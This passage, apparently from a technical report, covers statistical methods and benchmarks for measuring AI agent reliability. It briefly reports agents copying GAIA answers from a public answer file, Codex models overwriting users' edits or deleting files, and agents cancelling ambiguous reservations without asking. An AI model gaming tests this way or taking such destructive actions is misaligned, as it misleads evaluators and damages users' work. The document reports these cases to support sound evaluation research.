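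In the main reply, Gus Hamilton fitted the same data with a Weibull curve, which gives the chance of success on a task of length t as exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ). Here λ sets the time scale and k determines whether the risk per minute rises or falls. Ord's model is the special case k = 1, where the risk is constant. For AI agents k was around 0.6, and for humans 0.37. Both values are below 1, so the risk falls as a task goes on. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and gave up the constant rate.

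This means that agents fail less often on very long tasks than Ord first predicted, but more often on short ones. Take an agent that succeeds half the time on ten-hour tasks. With a constant risk, it would reach 99% success on tasks of about nine minutes, but with k = 0.6 it would do so only on tasks of about 30 seconds. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a task length for 99% success about 20 times longer. Ord concludes that such figures are "deeply uncertain", and I would trust a direct test on short tasks over any of the three curves.

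The falling risk doesn't prove that agents recover from their errors. Ord noted in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern even if the risk within each task were constant. METR's data also compare tasks of different lengths, measured by how many minutes they take a human, so they cannot show at which step of a run an agent goes wrong.

### When the grader makes mistakes

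Reviewing 30,000 runs by hand is impractical, so testers usually have an automatic judge, often another language model, label each run as good or failed. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1%, and the judge catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 0.5% of good runs. Out of 100,000 runs, 100 are failures, and the judge flags 90 of them. It also flags about 500 of the 99,900 good runs. The reported failure rate is therefore 0.59%, nearly six times the true rate, and only about 15% of the flagged runs are actual failures.

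In this example, missed failures can lower the reported rate by at most a tenth, while false alarms multiply it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect at Pinterest, where a language model labels sampled content to estimate how much of what users see breaks the rules. *HALLMARK* (2026) found a more extreme case among models that check citations. If 2% of citations are bad, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flags are false alarms.

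If the tester knows the judge's error rates, she can work backwards. Write c for the share of failures the judge catches and f for the share of good runs it wrongly flags. The reported rate is c × true rate + f × (1 − true rate), and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (reported rate − f) / (c − f)

In the example this is (0.00590 − 0.005)/(0.9 − 0.005), or 0.1%. Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen correction, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it for language-model judges. The tester has to estimate c and f from runs that people have labelled, and the paper gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in those estimates.

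When failures are rare, the uncertainty in f can be larger than the failure rate itself. If she thinks f is 0.4% when it is really 0.5%, the corrected rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%. If she thinks it is 0.6%, the corrected rate is negative. With 1,000 hand-labelled good runs, the uncertainty in f alone gives an estimate of 0.1% a margin of error of about half a percentage point. Reducing that margin to 0.05 points would take about 95,000 labelled runs, enough that she would hardly need the judge.

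Having people read only the flagged runs takes less work. In the example, they would read about 590 runs, confirm 90 as failures, and divide by 0.9 to account for the failures the judge missed. This removes false alarms from the estimate, but it requires knowing what share of failures the judge catches. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) shows how this can go wrong with automatic labels for remote jobs. In one dataset, 9 of the 26 job advertisements that a classifier flagged were false alarms, which people would find by reading the flagged advertisements. In another, the bias came entirely from remote jobs that the classifier missed, so reading the flagged advertisements would not have revealed it.

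Reading unflagged runs at random doesn't help much when only one in 10,000 contains a missed failure. A tester can instead mix known failures into the records and count how many the judge catches, though known failures may be easier to spot than unknown ones.

Comparing agents adds a further risk, because a judge may grade one more accurately than the other. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on multiple-choice questions and corrected both scores using the judge's error rates on only one of the models. In one subject, the corrected scores ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. Fiedler recommends checking c − f separately for each model, because the correction divides by this difference and becomes unstable when it is small.

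### Failures too rare to observe

Some failures matter even when they are too rare for any practical test to reveal. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's deployment simulation, which replays recorded tasks with a new model, loses resolution as events become rarer. A simulation covered in a later section had 54,218 tasks. Even if none of them had failed, the true failure rate could still be about one in 18,000. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate rates without waiting for failures to happen.

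A request that produces a safe response may still have a small chance of producing a bad one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the request's elicitation probability. For a specific bad output, they can calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, even if the output never appears. They then measure how the highest elicitation probabilities grow with the number of requests, and extend the trend to larger numbers of requests.

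Suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from −6 to −4. Jones and colleagues assume that it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of requests. The riskiest request in 10,000 should then have a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%. In practice, they fit a straight line to the ten highest probabilities, after transforming them so that this pattern becomes linear.

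Forecasts of the highest risk among 90,000 requests, made from 900 requests, were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of the misuse cases. That is rough, but it may be enough for a developer to decide whether to worry. The method relies on later requests coming from the same distribution as the test requests, which may not hold when users find new uses for an agent or attackers adapt. The tests covered harmful instructions and multiple-choice questions about misbehaviour, which are much simpler than a 70-step booking.

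A second family of methods makes the failure more common, measures it, and works back to the original rate. In importance sampling, a tester samples from an altered model that fails often, then weights each failure by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) searched for inputs that lead to a rare output and found that importance sampling worked better than both ordinary sampling and extrapolation from the model's internal activity, at least in small models. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the main weakness of importance sampling, which is that the altered model may rarely fail in some of the ways the original does. If an agent sometimes pays twice because a page is slow, but the altered version almost always fails by choosing the wrong date, the estimate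 will usually miss the double payments.

Reichherzer and colleagues' method, ALE, applies to models that a developer has fine-tuned (trained further) to avoid a particular failure. Their main example is a small model that should compare secret passwords without leaking timing information. Neither the original model nor the fine-tuned one typically fails in 2,000 attempts. The researchers use the difference between the two models' word probabilities to push the model in the opposite direction to the fine-tuning until failures become common, and collect 124 failures in 1,024 attempts. They use the word probabilities in those failures to estimate how fast the failure rate changes along that direction, then extrapolate back to the fine-tuned model's failure rate.

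Of ALE's 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. ALE could estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000 with around 1,000 labelled attempts, where direct measurement can take hundreds of thousands. The method needs full access to the word probabilities of both models, which a customer who rents an agent does not have. It also assumes that the slope measured where failures are common still holds where they are rare. Reichherzer and colleagues could check this only by running the large direct tests that the method is meant to replace.

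## Benchmarks that run the same task many times

Most benchmarks run each task once and report the share of tasks the agent completed. An agent that scores 80% might fail on the same tasks every time or on different ones each time, and a tester can only find out which by running every task several times. She can then summarise the results with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k do.

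### Calculating pass@k and pass^k

If an agent completes a task with probability p and its runs are independent, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k is pᵏ. A tester doesn't know p. She knows only that c of her n runs succeeded, and she can estimate both measures from those counts:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a, and it is zero if b is larger than a. The formula for pass^k gives the share of all possible sets of k runs out of the n that contain only successes. The formula for pass@k subtracts from 1 the share of sets that contain only failures.

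Suppose an agent books the right flight in 8 runs out of 10. There are 210 ways to choose four of the ten runs, and 70 of them contain only successes, so pass^4 is 70/210, or 1/3. Only two runs failed, so every set of four includes at least one success, and pass@4 is 1.

Simply raising the observed success rate to the fourth power, which gives 0.8⁴ = 0.41, overestimates pass^4 on average. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on every task, so its true pass^2 is 25%, and a tester runs each task twice. The agent succeeds twice on about a quarter of the tasks, which each count as 1, and once on about half, which each count as 0.5², or 0.25. The rest count as 0, so the average is about 37.5%. The formula counts a task with one success as 0, which gives the correct average of 25%.

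Suppose two agents each complete 80% of a benchmark's booking tasks. One fails all multi-city bookings, which make up a fifth of the tasks, and completes the rest. The other has a 20% chance of failing each task.

| Agent | Accuracy | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails on multi-city routes | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Fails at random | 80% | 99.8% | 41% |

Pass^k measures success across repeats of a single task, so it is more useful to an airline that receives the same request from thousands of customers than to a traveller whose requests vary. If she makes four requests drawn at random from this benchmark, either agent has a 41% chance of completing all four, because each request has a one in five chance of failing. She would still do better with the agent that fails on multi-city routes, provided she knows about the weakness and books those trips herself.

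### τ-bench and its answer key

Yao, Shinn, Razavi and Narasimhan introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, a benchmark in which the agent works in customer service for an airline or an online shop. Each task has a database of bookings or orders, a set of company rules, and a simulated customer with a goal, such as moving to an earlier flight. The agent talks to the customer and uses tools to read and change the database. It passes only if the database ends up in the correct state.

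*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) recounts the best-known result. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 61% of the shop tasks in a single run, but its pass^8 was only 25%. Its pass^8 would have been 2% (0.61⁸) if it had had the same 61% chance on every task, and 61% if it had always failed on the same tasks. GPT-4o was between these two cases, completing some tasks nearly every time and many others only sometimes.

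Repeating a task does not correct for a wrong answer key. Rabanser and colleagues cite an audit by Cuadron and colleagues (2025) that found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including incorrect answers and ambiguous instructions. If all of those errors had made their tasks impossible to pass, a perfect agent would have scored 52%. It would also have looked perfectly consistent, because it would have failed the same 24 tasks in every run. On the remaining 26 tasks, all the models were more accurate. Their confidence also matched their results better, because a model that was sure of a correct answer no longer counted as overconfident.

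### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University built the most detailed set of measures for repeated runs. Their February 2026 preprint covered 14 models, and the final version covers 15, from Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026). They tested each model on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks in which the audit found no errors, and on 165 questions from GAIA, many of which require browsing the web. They divide reliability into four dimensions, measured by twelve metrics.

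| Dimension | Metrics | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, same mix of actions, same order of actions, same cost | Run each task five times |
| Robustness | Faulty tools, changed data formats, reworded instructions | Divide accuracy under the change by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | Ask the agent afterwards how confident it is, from 0 to 100 |
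| Safety | Share of tasks without a violation, severity of violations | Have GPT-4o read the record of each run |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. It improved only a little over the 24 months of releases, while accuracy climbed steadily. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a web page with the latest results, shows that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. None of the 15 models was released after May 2026, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

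### Whether repeated runs agree

Outcome consistency measures whether an agent's runs of a task all succeed or all fail, but the preprint calculated it incorrectly. For each task, it divided the variance of the five results by the largest variance possible at that success rate, then subtracted the ratio from 1. But it calculated the variance with the formula for estimating a population's variance from a sample, which divides by four instead of five. Every task with mixed results therefore had a ratio of 5/4 and a score of −1/4, which the program raised to zero. As a result, the metric equaled the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed.

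Four readers noticed the mistake. The final version uses (2s − 1)², where s is the share of runs that succeeded.

| Successes in five runs | Preprint score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The corrected scores on the tracker range from 0.55 to 0.87. The most accurate agent, at 80.0%, scores 0.85. The table's figures imply that the agent's five runs disagreed on 16% to 23% of tasks. If a company used this agent to handle refund requests, about one request in five could end differently depending on the run.

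The new formula still has two quirks. An agent with a 50% chance of succeeding in each run of every task should score 0, but with only five runs per task it scores 0.2 on average, because on some tasks four or all five runs have the same result by chance. The formula also counts failing every time as perfect consistency. The least accurate agent on the tracker completes 16.7% of tasks and has the fifth-highest outcome consistency, 0.80. This may partly explain the slow progress in consistency, since weak older models get credit for tasks they fail in every run.

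The agents chose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order, which makes it harder to audit a run or undo its steps, even when the result is correct. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to the larger models having more ways to solve a task. They ran most models at temperature zero, a setting at which a model always picks its most probable next word. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, don't offer this setting, so they were not tested under quite the same conditions as the other models. Agents run at a higher temperature may be less consistent than those in the study.

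### Faulty tools and reworded requests

Most models coped well with tool failures, but they may have faced few of them. Rabanser and colleagues inject a fault, such as a timeout or a server error, into 20% of tool calls. In the code printed in their paper, however, the fault injector then retries the call up to three times, with successive recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 10.5%, so only about 2% of calls return a fault to the agent. If the experiments used this code, the near-perfect scores show that agents can handle an occasional fault, and a test in which 20% of calls returned a fault might have revealed differences between models.

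Rewording the request caused more trouble. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and missing capitals. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a good deal on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the limited set of tools in τ-bench limits the effect of a small misreading, whereas on the open web an agent that reads a question slightly differently may run an entirely different search.

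The paraphrases are not always equivalent to the original. One sample question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One paraphrase names France and Paris, which removes most of the reasoning the question requires. The only filters the paper describes remove formatting leftovers and very short outputs. Easier paraphrases like this one would hide some of the harm rewording does to performance, so agents may be more sensitive to wording than the scores suggest.

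### Whether an agent knows when it has failed

If an agent could tell which of its bookings had probably gone wrong, the traveller would need to check only those. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence, but an agent with 80% accuracy can achieve this by stating 80% every time, which doesn't help her find the failures. Discrimination measures how often a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 means that the ratings are no better than chance at telling the two apart.

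Calibration improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, but nearly all the agents remained badly overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination improved somewhat on τ-bench but stayed flat or got worse on GAIA. It ranges from 0.54 to 0.75 across the 15 agents on the tracker. Rabanser and colleagues also calculated how accurate each agent would be if it handed over the tasks it was least sure of. For most models on τ-bench, this worked no better than handing over tasks at random.

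The overall score uses the Brier score, which is 1 minus the average squared gap between the agent's confidence (as a fraction) and the result (1 or 0). It rises with the agent's accuracy as well as with how well its confidence matches its results. The tracker's most accurate agent scores 0.81, with a discrimination of only 0.54. It would have scored 0.84 (1 − 0.8 × 0.2) by answering "80%" after every task. An agent can therefore have a respectable predictability score and give its user almost no help in finding the bad bookings.

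### Wrong charges and severity

GPT-4o checked the records of the τ-bench runs for violations such as skipping an identity check or changing a booking without permission. For every model, the most common violation was a wrong amount of money, such as a refund larger than the customer had paid. The newest models broke the rules much less often than the older ones, and serious violations were rare.

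The safety score is

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

with severity weights of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The tracker's figures support Rabanser and colleagues' choice to keep this score out of the overall one. Every one of the 15 agents has a higher safety score than overall score, so averaging safety in would have made all of them look better. Even kept separate, the score can hide a rare catastrophe, because a disaster in 1% of tasks and a minor slip in 4% both give 0.99.

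The weights also make violations look less serious. The instructions to GPT-4o describe a severity of 6 to 8 out of 10 as high, with exposure of personal data as an example, but the score treats this range as medium. It treats everything the instructions call medium as low.

False alarms could also inflate the reported violation rates. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 1% of clean runs, about half the violations reported for an agent with a 2% rate would be false. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge the problem and leave human checks to future work. The τ-bench sample is also small. Five runs of each of 26 tasks make 130 runs, so a 2% violation rate means only two or three runs with violations.

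### Longer tasks

Most τ-bench tasks are short. To find out how reliability changes with length, Khanal and colleagues wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They divided the tasks evenly among four length categories, from under five minutes of human work to over two hours. Ten models with openly available weights attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, completing 23,392 runs in total. The researchers put the cost at about half a cent per run, so repeating runs can be inexpensive.

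On average, the models completed 76.3% of the shortest tasks and 52.1% of the longest, but the drop depended heavily on the type of work. Khanal and colleagues also gave partial credit for finished subtasks. By this measure, software scores fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while document processing scores hardly changed, from 0.74 to 0.71. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls, while comparable software tasks need 15 to 25, so an agent has fewer chances to go wrong on the document tasks.

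A ranking based on short tasks can mislead a buyer who needs an agent for long ones. GLM-4.5 Air scored highest on the shortest tasks (94.9%) but fell to fourth on the longest (66.7%). Giving the agents a notepad to record what they had learned did not help any of the ten models and made six of them worse, perhaps because writing and rereading the notes used up their steps.

Eight of the ten models in the study did better on long tasks than independent errors would predict, although Khanal and colleagues argue that success falls faster with length than such errors would predict. They treat a long task (30 minutes to two hours) as four short ones, so the predicted success rate is the short-task rate raised to the fourth power. Their example is Qwen3 30B, which completed 75.8% of the shortest tasks and 22.2% of the long ones, below the predicted 33% (0.758⁴). But DeepSeek V3, one of the eight,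 completed 84.8% of long tasks when the prediction was 74%. The results for these eight models fit better with Ord's finding that the risk of failure falls as tasks get longer.

The study also reports that results varied more on longer tasks for the strongest models and less for the weakest, and calls this variation a sign of capability. A pass-or-fail result with success rate p has variance p(1 − p), which is largest at 50%. Qwen3 32B's average success rate fell from 72.7% on the two shorter task lengths to 48.8% on the two longer ones. Those averages alone imply a long-to-short variance ratio of 1.26, exactly what the study found. The predictions for most of the other models are also close, so the ratio gives a buyer little information beyond the success rates. Despite the paper's title, its main tables report single-run success and partial credit. Pass^3 by task length would have shown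 directly whether agents become less repeatable on long tasks.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) measured accuracy at each step of long runs. Average accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of a run to 0.44 in the last third. The drop may come from early errors carrying forward. The first error typically came about a third of the way through, and agents rarely recovered from it, so it would have made many of the later steps wrong. This is a simpler explanation than agents making new mistakes more often as a run goes on.

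### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR, whose data Ord used, summarises an agent's success on long tasks as a 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which the agent succeeds half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the researchers run an agent six times on each task, fit a curve that relates success to task length, and find the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is where the same curve crosses 80%.

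The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is large. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR figures relayed in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Ord's original constant-risk model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, and the falling-risk curve that replaced it predicts about 21 minutes. Someone told that GPT-5 can do two-hour tasks may not realise that it fails one time in five on 25-minute tasks.

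Later models have much longer horizons, and METR has had trouble measuring them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Few tasks in the suite are that long, and the human times for them are mostly guesses. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more (METR, 2026).

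*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the differences between individual people, would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data are therefore more reliable for forecasting than for judging whether an agent can handle a particular four-hour job.

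The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for an agent. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-5's 80% horizon is between 2 and 30 minutes, so a small change in its success rate could change its horizon a lot.

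METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. METR expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend to the other two, but a user cannot work out from the trend alone how long a task she can safely hand over today.

An agent with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may still succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third of the tasks, failed in all six on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its pass^6 was therefore about 33%, compared with the 1.6% expected if every run were a coin toss. Its pass@6 was about 67%, so five more attempts after the first would still have left a third of the tasks unsolved.

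In November 2026, METR published results from a new task suite in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The suite includes far longer tasks and some that require judgement (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The models kept improving on tasks that a program can check but did worse on the others. For example, METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

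### Tests on live websites

τ-bench runs on a simulated database, whereas a travel agent has to deal with real airline websites that change without notice. Some benchmarks send agents to live sites. The difficulty is that the correct answer can change after the tester has written it down. Khanal and colleagues accept a range of values in their web research tasks for this reason. Online-Mind2Web, a 2025 benchmark, uses human graders, who can judge a run by what the site showed at the time.

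An agent on the live web can also look up the answers. The Princeton researchers found many runs in which agents went straight to a public copy of GAIA's answer file. The answers were also in a folder that the agents could access on the test computer. The team has since blocked both routes. Other faults in the setup caused agents to fail. For example, a missing piece of software made them fail every task with an Excel file. Both kinds of flaw make an agent look more consistent than it is, because it passes every time it copies the answer and fails every time the task is impossible.

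Running the same task many times is harder on a live site. A tester who runs the Seattle to Boston booking five times buys five tickets. She can stop the agent before it pays, but then she doesn't test the payment, where a mistake costs the most. The site may also change between runs. If the cheapest fare sells out after the second run, the third may fail for reasons unrelated to the agent. Simulated sites avoid these problems but are less realistic, so a company needs both kinds of test to learn how repeatable its agent is and how well it handles real websites.

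### What fixed benchmarks miss

An agent's failure rate on a benchmark depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose an agent completes 95% of simple bookings and 60% of multi-city ones. It would score 77.5% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each, but would succeed 91.5% of the time for customers if only one in ten of their bookings were multi-city. Rabanser and colleagues point out that engineers normally define reliability for a known pattern of use, but nobody has one for agents because users can ask for anything. Pass^k also depends on the mix of tasks, however many times the tester repeats each one.

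Benchmark tasks are also tidier than real ones. A real traveller might add a passenger halfway through a booking, or expect the agent to remember that she hates early flights. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and its human completion times correspond to those of a new hire or contractor who doesn't know the project. When METR's researchers judged agents' work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks, performance dropped substantially.

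Airlines also redesign their websites after a test, and companies update the models behind their agents. Rabanser and colleagues changed field names and date formats in their tests, but did not test larger changes, such as a new database structure or a new version of a tool. They recommend repeating the tests regularly, because an agent's reliability can decline without anyone noticing.

They also argue that their metrics could have given early warning of several well-known failures, including Operator's purchase of the eggs, which a check for missing confirmations would have flagged. This argument relies on hindsight, as they did not test Operator, and OpenAI released it despite having run such a check.

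Finally, a benchmark can record damage only if its environment contains something to damage. In τ-bench, an agent can cancel bookings and get refunds wrong, but there are no family photos to delete or saved credit cards to misuse. An agent could pass every task in all five runs without having the chance to make either of those mistakes, which is why some researchers plant hazards in their tests.

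## Tests that give the agent something to damage

Suppose a traveller has two reservations to Boston in her airline account, one for herself and one for her mother, and she asks an agent to cancel "the Boston reservation". A careless agent cancels whichever one it finds first, while a careful agent looks at both and asks which she means. Both agents would pass if the account held only one reservation, so a tester who wants to tell them apart has to add the second. The added reservation is a planted hazard, something placed in a test environment that a careless agent would damage, disclose or spend.

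The test also needs a safe way to finish the task. Here the agent can ask the simulated traveller which reservation to cancel. Without a safe route, an agent could avoid damage only by giving up, and the test would reward agents that refuse to work. After the run, the grader checks that the right reservation is gone, that the other one is still there, and that the agent's final message is accurate. A good tester also repeats the request with only one reservation in the account, to find out whether the agent would have cancelled anything at all. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes simulated workplaces designed the same way, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources but always a safe way to complete the task.

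Ruan and colleagues introduced ToolEmu, an early test environment for agents, in 2023. A language model imitates the tools, so a tester can invent a bank account or a mailbox without building one. According to *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), ToolEmu gives each run one grade for the risks the agent's actions create and another for how well they serve the user, because a bolder agent may be both more helpful and more dangerous. However, an imitated tool may not respond as the real one would.

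### Overwriting the user's edits

OpenAI has published scores on one planted-hazard test since November 2025. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) explains that the test arose after OpenAI noticed that its Codex models, which write software, were more likely to attempt something destructive when they came across edits the user had made during the run. For example, if a programmer corrects a line in a file while the agent is working on it, the agent might restore its own version and erase the correction. Ordinary requests can also be dangerous, because an agent told to "clean the folder" may choose a command that deletes far more than the user wanted.

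OpenAI tried to correct this with reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good runs. A simulated user made conflicting edits while the model worked, and the model earned a reward if it didn't revert them. OpenAI then built an evaluation to check whether the training had worked. These are its scores for avoiding destructive actions, where 1 is perfect:

| System card | Scores |
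|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | GPT-5-Codex 0.66, GPT-5.1-Codex 0.70, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 0.75 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | GPT-5.2-Codex 0.76, GPT-5.3-Codex 0.88, GPT-5.4 Thinking 0.86, GPT-5.5 0.90 |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | GPT-5.5 0.88, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.83, GPT-5.6 Terra 0.81, GPT-5.6 Luna 0.73 |

Training may not account for all of the improvement. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 12 points higher than GPT-5.2-Codex, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) mentions that the company had also added harness instructions telling the model to clarify conflicting edits with the user before continuing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) confirms that earlier models had extra cautionary instructions both in the evaluation and in use, and says that the GPT-5.6 models learned to manage without them.

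This complicates the comparison between GPT-5.5 and Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. OpenAI doesn't specify whether GPT-5.5 kept its extra instructions when it scored 0.88. If it did, Sol faced a harder test. OpenAI also doesn't report the number of tasks, and a tester would need about 380 per model to distinguish a five-point gap from chance at the usual 95% level. Still, the drop may be real. In separate coding tests, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user wanted, though it rarely did so (a later section describes deletions by Codex in the same month).

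OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) added a related test, in which the agent has to undo its own changes after a long run and leave the user's in place. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports results very different from those of the original test. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 for avoiding destructive actions but only 0.08 for preserving the user's work during a clean-up. A programmer who had seen only the original scores would not have known that asking for a clean-up was so risky. GPT-5.2-Codex did worse than GPT-5.3-Codex on the original test but better on this one, with 0.18. GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI trained specifically for this situation, scored 0.53. GPT-5.5 was much better than GPT-5.4 Thinking at reverting its own changes perfectly (0.52 against 0.18), but hardly better at protecting the user's (0.57 against 0.53).

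### An agent that does nothing damages nothing

An agent that never changes a file would get a perfect score for avoidance. The GPT-5.6 system card therefore adds a combined score, which counts a run only if the agent completed the task correctly and overwrote nothing it should have kept. GPT-5.5 and Sol both score 0.44. If the scores are shares of runs, each model failed to complete the task correctly, overwrote something it should have kept, or both, in 56% of its runs.

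| Model | Overwrote something | Overwrote nothing but failed the task | Succeeded at both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 12% | 44% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17% | 39% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 19% | 44% | 37% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 27% | 41% | 32% |

GPT-5.5 failed to do the job in half of the runs in which it did no damage, so its 0.88 is less impressive than it first appears. But the combined score can mislead too, because it makes GPT-5.5 and Sol look equal although Sol overwrote something about 40% more often. A programmer needs both scores to choose between them. On these figures, she should prefer GPT-5.5 unless she has good backups, in which case she might not care which she uses.

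### Two reservations under one name

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a hazard much like the one in the case of the mother's reservation. In one task, a user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, but there are two reservations under that name. The agent can search, open a record and permanently cancel a reservation. The researchers kept the request the same and changed what the search returned. They wrote 16 such requests, ran each five times per condition, and tested 36 agents from many companies. They also ran some conditions on three models, the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI as of October 2026.

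When two records match, an agent that cancels one without asking first fails, even if it happens to pick the right one. The table shows how often the agents cancelled without asking.

| What the search returns | Earlier agents, average | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| First of two matches, with no sign of the other | 79% | 100% | 93% | 96% |
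| First match, and a note that others may exist | 79% | 3% | 14% | 9% |
| First match, with the limit mentioned only in the tool's description | 84% | 38% | 81% | 68% |
| First match, and a count of two | 54% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first row is the control. Mistral Large 3 never cancelled when it saw both matches, but this reflects a general tendency not to act, since it cancelled only 8% of the time when a single record matched. DeepSeek V3.2 also never cancelled when it saw both, but it cancelled 91% of the time with one record.

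When the search returned the first match and gave no sign of the other, even the newest models almost always cancelled. Zhao and colleagues prove that no agent could have done better without asking every time. Let α₁ be the probability that an agent cancels before asking anything when one record matches, and α₂ the same probability when two match. If everything the agent is allowed to read looks the same in both cases, then α₁ = α₂. The agent starts from the same request, so it makes each possible first move with the same probability. It then gets the same results back with the same probability, and this continues until it cancels or asks. If the two cases look slightly different, then

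|α₁ − α₂| ≤ ε

where ε is the largest difference between the two cases in the probability of any set of transcripts.

Telling the agent to be careful therefore can't solve the problem, because caution makes it less likely to cancel whether one record matches or two. The researchers added an instruction to stop and ask if more than one record matched. When the second match was hidden, every agent still cancelled about as often with two matching records as with one (within 9 percentage points), and 23 of the 36 cancelled much less often even when only one record matched.

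The agents deserve more of the blame when the search shows one reservation but reports a total of two. Most earlier agents could state the total correctly when asked, and some mentioned it in their reasoning just before cancelling anyway. When the search listed both reservations instead, the average error rate fell from 54% to 20%. The researchers controlled what the search returned, so the search tool caused this difference.

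Agents that opened the second record rarely cancelled, but this is weaker evidence because the agents chose whether to open it, and more careful agents may be both more likely to open it and less likely to cancel. Testing one model at different settings helps address this problem. When the researchers let gpt-oss-120b reason for longer, it opened the second record in 95% of runs, up from 8%, and cancelled in 3%, down from 95%. It still cancelled nearly every time when only one record matched, so it had become more selective.

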